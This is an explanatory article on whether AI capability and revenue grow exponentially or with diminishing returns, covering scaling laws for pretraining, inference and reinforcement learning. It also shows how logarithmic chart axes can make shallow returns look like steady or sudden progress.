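# Do AI capability and profits grow exponentially or with diminishing returns, and how do marketing charts exaggerate the growth?

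## What the shape of a growth curve means

Charts of AI progress since about 2020 show an exponential curve, a straight line or a curve that levels off, often for the same systems over the same years. AI companies and commentators who share their outlook tend to favour the exponential version, for revenue as well as capability. Critics reply that the underlying relationship is logarithmic, or that the steep part is the lower half of an S-curve. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they plot different quantities.

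Most of the systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, and then trains it further on tasks. Engineers use the word compute for the amount of calculation done in training or answering. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. To measure how the extra compute affects ability, researchers score the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A chart of AI progress usually plots two of three quantities (calendar time, resources and measured ability), and the shape of the curve depends on which two.

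### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: y = a + b × t. A quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 a year runs 10, 20, 30, 40. Its percentage growth falls every year (100%, 50%, 33%) even though it still gains 10 a year.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in y = a × r^t. A quantity that doubles every seven months is 32 times larger after 35 months and 1,024 times larger after 70. The same rate can leave very different impressions depending on how it is stated. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or to growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Exponential growth can also be slow, since an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

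Logarithmic growth adds a fixed amount to the output each time the input is multiplied by the same factor. The formula is y = a + b × log10(x), where x is usually a resource and rarely time. With a = 0 and b = 10, inputs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 produce outputs of 0, 10, 20 and 30. The first ten points take 9 extra units of input, the next ten take 90 and the ten after that take 900. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes the same pattern through doublings, with each doubling of effort bringing an improvement of the same size. The input required therefore grows exponentially with the quality of the output. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling and keeps rising as long as the input keeps multiplying.

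In a power law, y = a × x^b, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If b is one half, a hundredfold increase in input gives a tenfold increase in output, which is a diminishing return but a milder one than logarithmic growth. When b is negative, the output shrinks as the input grows, as a model's errors do with more training compute. Halving the error takes roughly ninety times the compute under a standard formula for the gains from training compute (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*).

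Logistic growth, the usual form of the S-curve, is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. With a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.69, successive yearly values can run 1.5, 3.0, 5.9, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94. Anyone who saw only the first four would correctly say that the quantity was roughly doubling every year. The yearly gain grows until the curve reaches its inflection point at 50, half the ceiling, and then shrinks. The ceiling is an asymptote, which means the curve approaches it but never reaches it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates the shape with an epidemic, in which infections multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease and tail off when few people are left to infect.

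### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis. The distance from 1 to 2 is therefore the same as the distance from 2 to 4 or from 8 to 16, as the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Arithmetic vs Logarithmic Line Charts* explains.

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary time along the bottom, exponential growth is a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate. If the line bends downwards, the percentage growth rate is falling, which can happen even while the absolute gains keep getting larger. For example, sales of 100, 200, 360 and 580 curve upwards on an ordinary axis because the gains grow (100, 160, 220), but they bend downwards on a logarithmic axis because the multiples shrink (2, 1.8, 1.6). A line that bends upwards on a logarithmic axis means growth is faster than exponential.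 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of one measure before fitting curves to it, so the candidate "exponential" fit for that measure is a double exponential in the original units.

A straight line means nearly the opposite when the logarithmic scale is on the horizontal axis and that axis measures a resource. Each equal step to the right then takes ten times as much of the resource as the step before it, but produces only the same gain. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this point about a chart of one model's accuracy on AIME, a contest for elite high-school mathematicians. The accuracy rises in straight lines as compute increases, but because the compute axis is logarithmic, the lines show severe diminishing returns.

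A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the slope of the line is the exponent b. A logistic curve is not straight on any of these charts, but parts of it can look straight, such as the early part when only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the middle when both axes are linear.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, *The Washington Post* and Vox plotted deaths on ordinary vertical axes, while the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* used logarithmic ones, according to the 2020 study *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. Either choice can mislead readers. In the experiment behind *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people who saw ordinary axes described the graph correctly about 90% of the time, but about 40% of them made mistakes when comparing curves and predicting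 future growth. People who saw logarithmic axes made better predictions but read the graph less accurately, because they assumed the small tick marks represented equal steps in value. On another question, people who saw ordinary axes underestimated the growth, while those who saw logarithmic axes overestimated it.

### Growth over time and returns to resources

In arguments about AI, "exponential" usually describes how ability or money grows over time, and "logarithmic" usually describes how ability grows with resources. Both can be true of the same system, yet people offer one as a rebuttal of the other. In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, a 2023 blog post and self-described rant, Lagerkvist objects to the claim that progress is exponential because improvements in language models look logarithmic, with a vast increase in training data yielding a modest gain. If improvements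 were exponential, Lagerkvist argues, adding a single new text to the training data would make a model significantly better. This rules out exponential returns to data, which few people have claimed, but it doesn't settle how much better models get each year, because the data and compute have also been multiplying.

If ability is logarithmic in compute, S = a + b × log10(C), and compute is exponential in time, C = r^t, then S = a + b × log10(r) × t. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so ability is linear in time, with a slope that depends on how fast compute grows.

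Vladimir Nesov applied this reasoning to AI in an online forum discussion, arguing that progress is better described as linear than exponential because it is logarithmic in resources, which grow exponentially with time. Nesov offers this as a loose description, no more quantitative than talk of exponential progress. On this account, diminishing returns produce steady progress that slows whenever resource growth slows. Progress would continue even after investment stopped climbing, because the falling price of computation would keep compute multiplying. Nesov's rough guess is that progress some time after 2029–2032 will be three times slower, so that a gain like that of the preceding two and a half years would take about eight.

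The economic value of AI does seem to grow exponentially, but Nesov argues that the value of almost any new technology does so early in its adoption, so this growth reveals little about how AI responds to resources. Nesov also concedes that one prominent measure of capability looks exponential in time or faster, which is more awkward for the argument. This measure is the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. The description of progress as linear therefore applies only to most benchmarks and to general impressions, and only in the units they happen to use.

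### One process in several pictures

The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the units, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model's score on some index starts at 100 and rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that the model can do one-hour tasks at the start, and that this length doubles with every 6 points. Since log10(4) is 0.602, the score grows linearly, by about 6 points a year, while the task length grows exponentially, doubling about once a year.

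The levelling-off curve also appears if the model takes a fixed test. In this example, it answers half the questions correctly at an ability score of 112, and every 6-point increase in that score multiplies its odds of a correct answer by four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index of ability, assumes this relationship for real benchmarks, in which a model's result is an S-shaped function of the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

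| Year | Compute | Score | Task length | Correct on fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 hour | 6% |
| 1 | 4 | 106 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 112 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 64 | 118 | 8 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 256 | 124 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 130 | 32 hours | 98% |

The same models produce differently shaped curves depending on what is plotted. The score against the year is a straight line. The score against compute, on ordinary axes, rises steeply and then nearly flattens. The first 15 extra units of compute added 12 points, and the last 768 added 6. Task length against the year is exponential, and the test result is an S-curve that passed its inflection point in year 2. The exponential column contains diminishing returns too, because task length grows with the square root of compute. Making tasks 32 times longer took about a thousand times as much compute.

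If compute instead grows only twofold a year, the score still rises in a straight line, but by about 3 points a year. Task length still grows exponentially, but it doubles every two years, and the fixed test takes four years to go from 6% to 50%. After five years the score is 115, the task length is just under six hours and the test result is 67%. The curve of score against compute is unchanged, but the models move along it half as fast. If the slowdown came in the middle of the period, the line of score against time would bend, and someone who had only the dates and scores could easily mistake the bend for a ceiling.

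The example's invented growth rates are close to real ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If budgets stopped growing and only hardware improved, compute would grow much more slowly. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. In the example, that rate would add about 1.7 points a year and double task length every three and a half years, which is not far from Nesov's threefold slowdown.

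The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmark scores into one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini that month to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's guide to the scale. At that rate, which may have changed since, 26 points amount to about five doublings, or tasks some 36 times longer. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the straight line and the exponential are the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

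Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism by which a steady gain on one scale can be a doubling on another. Suppose that a task consists of many independent steps, all of which must succeed, and that the model fails at 1% of steps. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% raises that length to 138 steps, and halving it again to 0.25% raises it to 277. Meanwhile, the success rate on a single step rises only from 99% to 99.75%, and it cannot exceed 100%. An engineer who checks the work after every step would see little change, but one who wants to hand over whole projects would see the length of a feasible project quadruple. Real tasks do not split into independent steps this neatly, and a model that corrects its own mistakes would do better than the formula suggests.

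The halving of task-length growth in the example also appears in the research literature. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the observation that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which themselves use compute, and that AI systems do not speed up research without more compute. It derives from this that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the training methods stay the same and the compute varies. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a common straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a shared slope accounting for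 91% of the variation. The line levelled off somewhat at the top. Correcting for models that had too little training data for their size improved the fit to 95%, but some of the bend remained, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat so few models as decisive.

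## The case that returns to training compute are logarithmic

OpenAI increased its training compute about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each new model was plainly better than the last, but Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that this record is less impressive than it looks. In other fields, he says, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring at least a perceptible improvement, and they would judge that a method that kept needing such large increases was scaling badly. His evidence comes from the AI industry's own research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or compute.

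### Prediction loss and the 2020 law

A language model learns from text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each prediction, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A probability of 50% for the right token means a loss of 0.69, 5% means about 3, and 0.25% means about 6. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

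Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that loss falls as a power law of compute, L = k × C^(−0.05), and that the relation holds across eight orders of magnitude. Under this law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much compute.

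Ord reads the same million-fold figure off the 2020 paper's chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by six orders of magnitude. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software stretched them so that the line would run from corner to corner. The line therefore looks like steady progress towards very low error, but its steepness on the page has no meaning. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and calculates that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Problems that computer scientists regard as tractable rarely involve powers above 3. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the industry had already increased compute a million-fold to halve the loss, that another halving would take another million-fold increase, and that at the one after that, "probably it's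 game over".

A power law with an exponent as small as 0.05 is nearly logarithmic. Starting from a loss of 3, four successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 2.67, 2.38, 2.12 and 1.89. The reductions are 0.33, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23, each slightly smaller than the one before. Logarithmic returns would keep the reductions equal, so "logarithmic" is a fair description of the loss, though it slightly overstates the returns.

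### The floor under the loss

Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Two years later a team at DeepMind put the flattening into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

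where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The constant E does not shrink, so it is an asymptote for the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor, because what comes before a word seldom settles what the word will be. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. The formula itself goes by the name Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

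The original fit gave E = 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it badly. Most of the misfit came from rounding in the published constants. The rest came from the fitting software stopping too early, as one of the original lead researchers confirmed. The corrected formula is L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366.

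Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The best use of a larger compute budget is to raise both by about the same factor, so a tenfold budget means about 3.2 times as many of each. The table starts from the Chinchilla model, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and applies the corrected formula. The last column applies the 2020 exponent of 0.05 from the same starting point.

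| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Total loss under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 | 1.759 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 | 1.568 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 | 1.397 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. That rate is much higher than the 11% in the 2020 law, but only 8% of the model's total loss was reducible to begin with, so the first tenfold increase lowers the total by less than 3%. The 2020 law describes models that are still far above the floor of 1.82. Applied to this model, it would put the loss below that floor after a single tenfold increase.

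Ord argues that Chinchilla makes the outlook worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where a pure power law would be straight. This is right for total loss, which no amount of compute could halve from 1.97. The reducible loss follows a steeper law, with an exponent of about 0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute, or roughly 90 times with the original constants. Reducible loss is the fairer measure of a model, because the rest comes from randomness in the text that no model could predict, and failing to predict it harms nobody. Needing 50 times the compute for each halving is still a steeply diminishing return, though it is far less than a million times.

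Current models seem to be close to the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates this floor at 0.593 bits per byte of text, a different unit for the same kind of loss, by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models on 512-byte passages. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.638, about 7% above that estimate, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682, about 15% above it. The estimate depends on the extrapolation, and the paper repeats its analysis with Kimi's loss as an alternative floor.

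A lower limit on the loss does not imply a limit on ability. A model that reached this minimum loss would predict the continuation of any text like its training data, including computer code and mathematical proofs, as well as any predictor could from the same context. Nobody knows how capable such a model would be.

### What later studies make of the exponents

Most published scaling exponents are close to 0.05, and only a few are near Chinchilla's 0.154 (0.18 after the correction). Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) surveyed them in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* and traced most of the gap to the floor, the irreducible part of the loss. Chinchilla's exponent applies only to the loss above the floor. Nearly all studies that fit a pure power law to total loss get about 0.05, and the same method gives about 0.05 on Chinchilla's own data.

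GPT-4 is a good test of which form is right. OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Ferbach and colleagues extracted the points from OpenAI's chart and fitted them both ways. A pure power law gave an exponent of 0.067 and accounted for 96% of the variation, while a power law with a floor gave 0.120 and accounted for 99.99%. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

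The floor is hard to measure, because a high floor that the loss approaches quickly can look much like a low floor that it approaches slowly. In their own experiments on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, Ferbach and colleagues fitted the loss extremely closely with a sum of two power laws and a floor of only about 0.1. The term that dominates at large scale has an exponent of 0.03, so halving that term would take about ten billion times the compute. If that pattern held for much larger models, Ord's million-fold figure would be optimistic. But these models are small, and the GPT-4 points cover a far wider range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations.

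Researchers still disagree about the formula. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes their designs imply, but that the fitted constants are nearly the same with either set of sizes. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the formula often fits worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. *Skaling* (2026) modifies it by raising the sum of the size and data terms to an additional fitted power. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

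Whether researchers can improve the exponent matters more than its exact value. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent follows from general features of today's models, including the softmax, which turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, and the way models represent more concepts than their internal representations have dimensions. From these features they derive a reducible loss proportional to compute to the power of −1/6, so each halving takes 64 times the compute. They find good agreement with this prediction in the Chinchilla models and in Farseer, a separately designed family. On this view, better data and designs lower the whole loss curve but don't change the exponent, unless researchers find a different kind of model. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

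Barkeshli and colleagues have evidence that complicates the hypothesis that the exponents are fixed. They trained small models on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it, and the exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, had much less effect. In experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, the standard optimiser needed up to 40% more compute than the best new one to reach the same loss, yet the exponents were almost identical. Ord argues that better methods in general also reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the shape of the curve. Epoch AI estimates that such methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year.

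### From loss to ability

Users want working code and correct answers, which loss doesn't measure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the scaling argument into computing budgets and pass rates on tests of AI-written programs. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would apparently reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one 90%. Halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% would therefore cost a thousand times as much.

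The same report noted that the record pass rates were already higher than all of these figures, including the 90% projected for a trillion dollars, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. The projection may have been right about the effect of a bigger budget alone, but it poorly predicted how well AI would write code. Scores on the test also can't exceed 100%, so some of the flattening would have appeared however fast the underlying ability grew.

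The link between loss and ability is also looser than Ord's calculation suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. On a large public collection of text, Chinchilla's loss was about 3.5% lower than Gopher's on web pages, 5% lower on scientific papers and 11% lower on computer code. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher, and gave nearly a fifth fewer wrong answers. Because the two models used the same compute, this comparison doesn't measure returns to compute, but it shows a small fall in loss alongside a much larger fall in mistakes.

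An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that one token in fifty takes real understanding to predict, such as the result of a calculation, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The probability it gives to the right answer then rises from 14% to 61%. If its loss on the other forty-nine tokens, many of them easy or unpredictable, stays the same, the average loss falls by only 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 that the first tenfold increase removes in the table above.

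*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits benchmark results, rather than the loss, directly to compute. In its formula, minus the logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power law towards a floor as compute increases. If the floor is zero and the pass rate starts at 10%, halving that logarithm three times raises the pass rate to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. Each halving requires the same large multiple of compute, but a user would notice every one of these improvements. The fitted exponent depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem, so no single exponent describes the return to compute, even on one benchmark. A variant of the formula with separate terms for model size and data fits better overall but has a comparatively large error for the model with the most compute, which matters most for forecasting.

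Gains can also continue as the loss approaches its floor, the constant term. The LessWrong discussion *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites a 2020 paper on other kinds of generative model, in which performance on follow-on tasks, such as classification, kept improving as the loss neared that floor.

Ord concludes that measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources, but that the effects on the world and the financial returns may scale much better. The scaling pioneers Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper who now heads Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had good reason to be impressed by such a shallow curve because they saw that compute had a great deal of room to grow. A large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system that could do more than half of all human work. A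 company can plan around a predictable return, even a poor one. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, adds that the plan keeps working only if hardware and methods keep getting more efficient.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

The economist Scott Sumner gave an intuitive version of the argument in a November 2024 Econlib post, *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. Sumner linked this to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

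The pseudonymous writer Gwern, an early proponent of scaling, replied in the comments that nobody in the field would have found this surprising. Returns had diminished from the start, researchers had measured by how much, and companies used those measurements to design their models. News of trouble would have to mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws, the definition given in Gwern's note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*. Ord claims that the curve is shallow, which would be true even if every new model landed exactly on it. The press claimed that new models had fallen below the curve, which is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.

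According to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people expected GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, to fall below the curve and show diminishing or even negative returns, but it did not.

Gwern also listed what could have gone wrong in 2024. A training run might have failed for technical reasons. A model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than the law implied, or predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks. The benchmarks might have improved while users noticed no difference. Or the companies might not have increased compute by much because they lacked large enough data centres. Only some of these would be reasons to doubt further gains.

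Ord told 80,000 Hours that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI launched it quietly and soon announced that it would retire it. Ord takes this as a sign of a kink in the curve, though he grants that performance is difficult to measure and that some people find the model impressive. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is a little over half of the 70-fold step between earlier GPT generations. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, it removes about a third of the reducible loss, whereas a 70-fold increase removes just over half. The power law therefore predicts a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the disappointment over GPT-4.5 does not by itself show that the model fell below the curve.

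## The case that returns to inference and reinforcement learning are logarithmic too

Two months before the press reported trouble with Orion, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that had improved in another way. It writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Reasoning models like o1 give developers two more places to use compute besides pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer a question, including its reasoning before the answer. A company pays for RL once, during training, but pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Ord compares pretraining to years of schooling, and inference to the time an employee gets for one job.

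### OpenAI's chart without numbers

OpenAI published two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, with one attempt at each problem. The first shows accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the second shows it against the compute spent on answering. In both plots the dots climb in a fairly straight line, and the caption reads that performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them, so readers could see that more compute helped but not how much compute each gain required.

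According to *OpenAI o1 Results* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, the right-hand plot means that accuracy rises linearly as compute rises exponentially. The announcement also reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME with a single attempt at each problem, against 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The 64-fold increase in attempts added nine percentage points, or 1.4 more problems on a 15-problem paper.

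### The log-x chart

Ord named this kind of picture the log-x chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. Its straight line hides diminishing returns, because each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor.

Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to about 80%, though some models level off earlier or climb more slowly. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight part of the curve has to be the middle of an S-curve. The table continues such a curve past 80% for a hypothetical model whose answers initially cost $1 each.

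| Inference compute | Cost per question | Score | Cost of each extra point, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $1 | 20% | |
| 10× | $10 | 50% | $0.30 |
| 100× | $100 | 80% | $3 |
| 1,000× | $1,000 | 94% | $64 |
| 10,000× | $10,000 | 98.5% | $2,100 |

The first three rows form a straight line on a log-x chart, yet each added point of accuracy takes ten times as much compute in the third row as in the second. The curve then flattens, and the compute needed per point rises about twentyfold in the next row and about thirtyfold in the one after. Growth looks better when measured in odds, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by four throughout the table.

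A straight line is also weak evidence of how well a model reasons. Ord compares o1's line with those from a brute-force experiment, in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those lines are roughly as straight between scores of 20% and 80%. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 10% chance of at least one success in ten tries, a 63% chance in a hundred, and near certainty in a thousand. Averaged over a benchmark whose problems vary in difficulty, these curves combine into one long, steady rise. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's plot isn't enough to tell. A line that climbed more steeply than brute force's, or levelled off at a higher score, would be better evidence.

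### Sudden jumps on the same axis

A logarithmic horizontal axis can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a score is proportional to compute, with no diminishing returns, and reaches 100% at 1,000 units. Models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units then score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. These points lie on a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one the first three stay near the bottom of the chart and the last is far above them.

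This was part of a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Their charts had training compute on a logarithmic axis, and on many tasks the scores stayed near random guessing over several factors of ten before rising sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model has to get ten tokens in a row right, and its chance on each goes from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. With partial credit, the improvement in several of the disputed cases looked smooth. The 2022 paper had already considered this explanation, and the jump is still real for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

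### RL at half the slope

In OpenAI's pair of plots, accuracy climbs only half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Ord measures the difference in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* The tick marks on a logarithmic axis repeat the same pattern for every factor of ten, so a reader can count the factors without any numbers. Ord finds that both axes cover almost exactly two factors of ten, a 100-fold range. Across that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 30 points of accuracy for inference and about 16 for RL.

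RL's slope is half that of inference, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. The 10,000 is a round number, and at 16.5 points per factor of ten, gaining 60 points would take somewhat over 4,000 times as much RL compute. Because of the difference in slope, tripling inference compute gives about the same gain as increasing RL compute tenfold.

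Ord checked the estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. On that chart, AIME accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the o1 figure. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart's compute axis must show RL compute, not total training compute, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining.

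Ord here puts the step between GPT generations at roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Published estimates, including one by Epoch AI, suggest that matching that step with inference would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord doubles those three factors of ten to six and concludes that RL would need a million times the compute for one such step.

Even with such poor returns, scaling RL was a bargain at first because companies had spent so little on it. On Ord's illustrative figures, RL added about 1% to the cost of training o1, and a tenfold increase for o3 would have brought that to 10%. If the increase saved users from needing three times as many reasoning tokens, it was an excellent deal for a company with many users. The bargain ends when RL costs as much as pretraining. xAI's launch chart for its model Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point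 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase in RL from there multiplies the training budget by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected that the leading companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase before cheap RL scaling ran out.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference often looks cheaper for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. But some tasks require more RL however long the model thinks, so inference can't replace RL there. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on a chart with an unnumbered axis. A better RL method can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used method. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the 10,000 to 100 and eliminate RL's disadvantage, although that comparison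 used far less compute than o1 or o3.

### Measurements of RL since o3

The comparison comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which fitted an S-curve to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. Later studies have mostly found the shape Ord described.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the part of the curve before the ceiling. They trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the success rate, which is a logarithmic return. But the amount was larger for models with more pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.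 If this holds for the largest models, a company that increases pretraining and RL together gets more from each tenfold increase in RL than Ord's fixed slope implies. Under the fitted law, the best share of compute for RL is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Ord has moved in a similar direction and writes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expects companies to settle on a mixture of pretraining, RL and inference.

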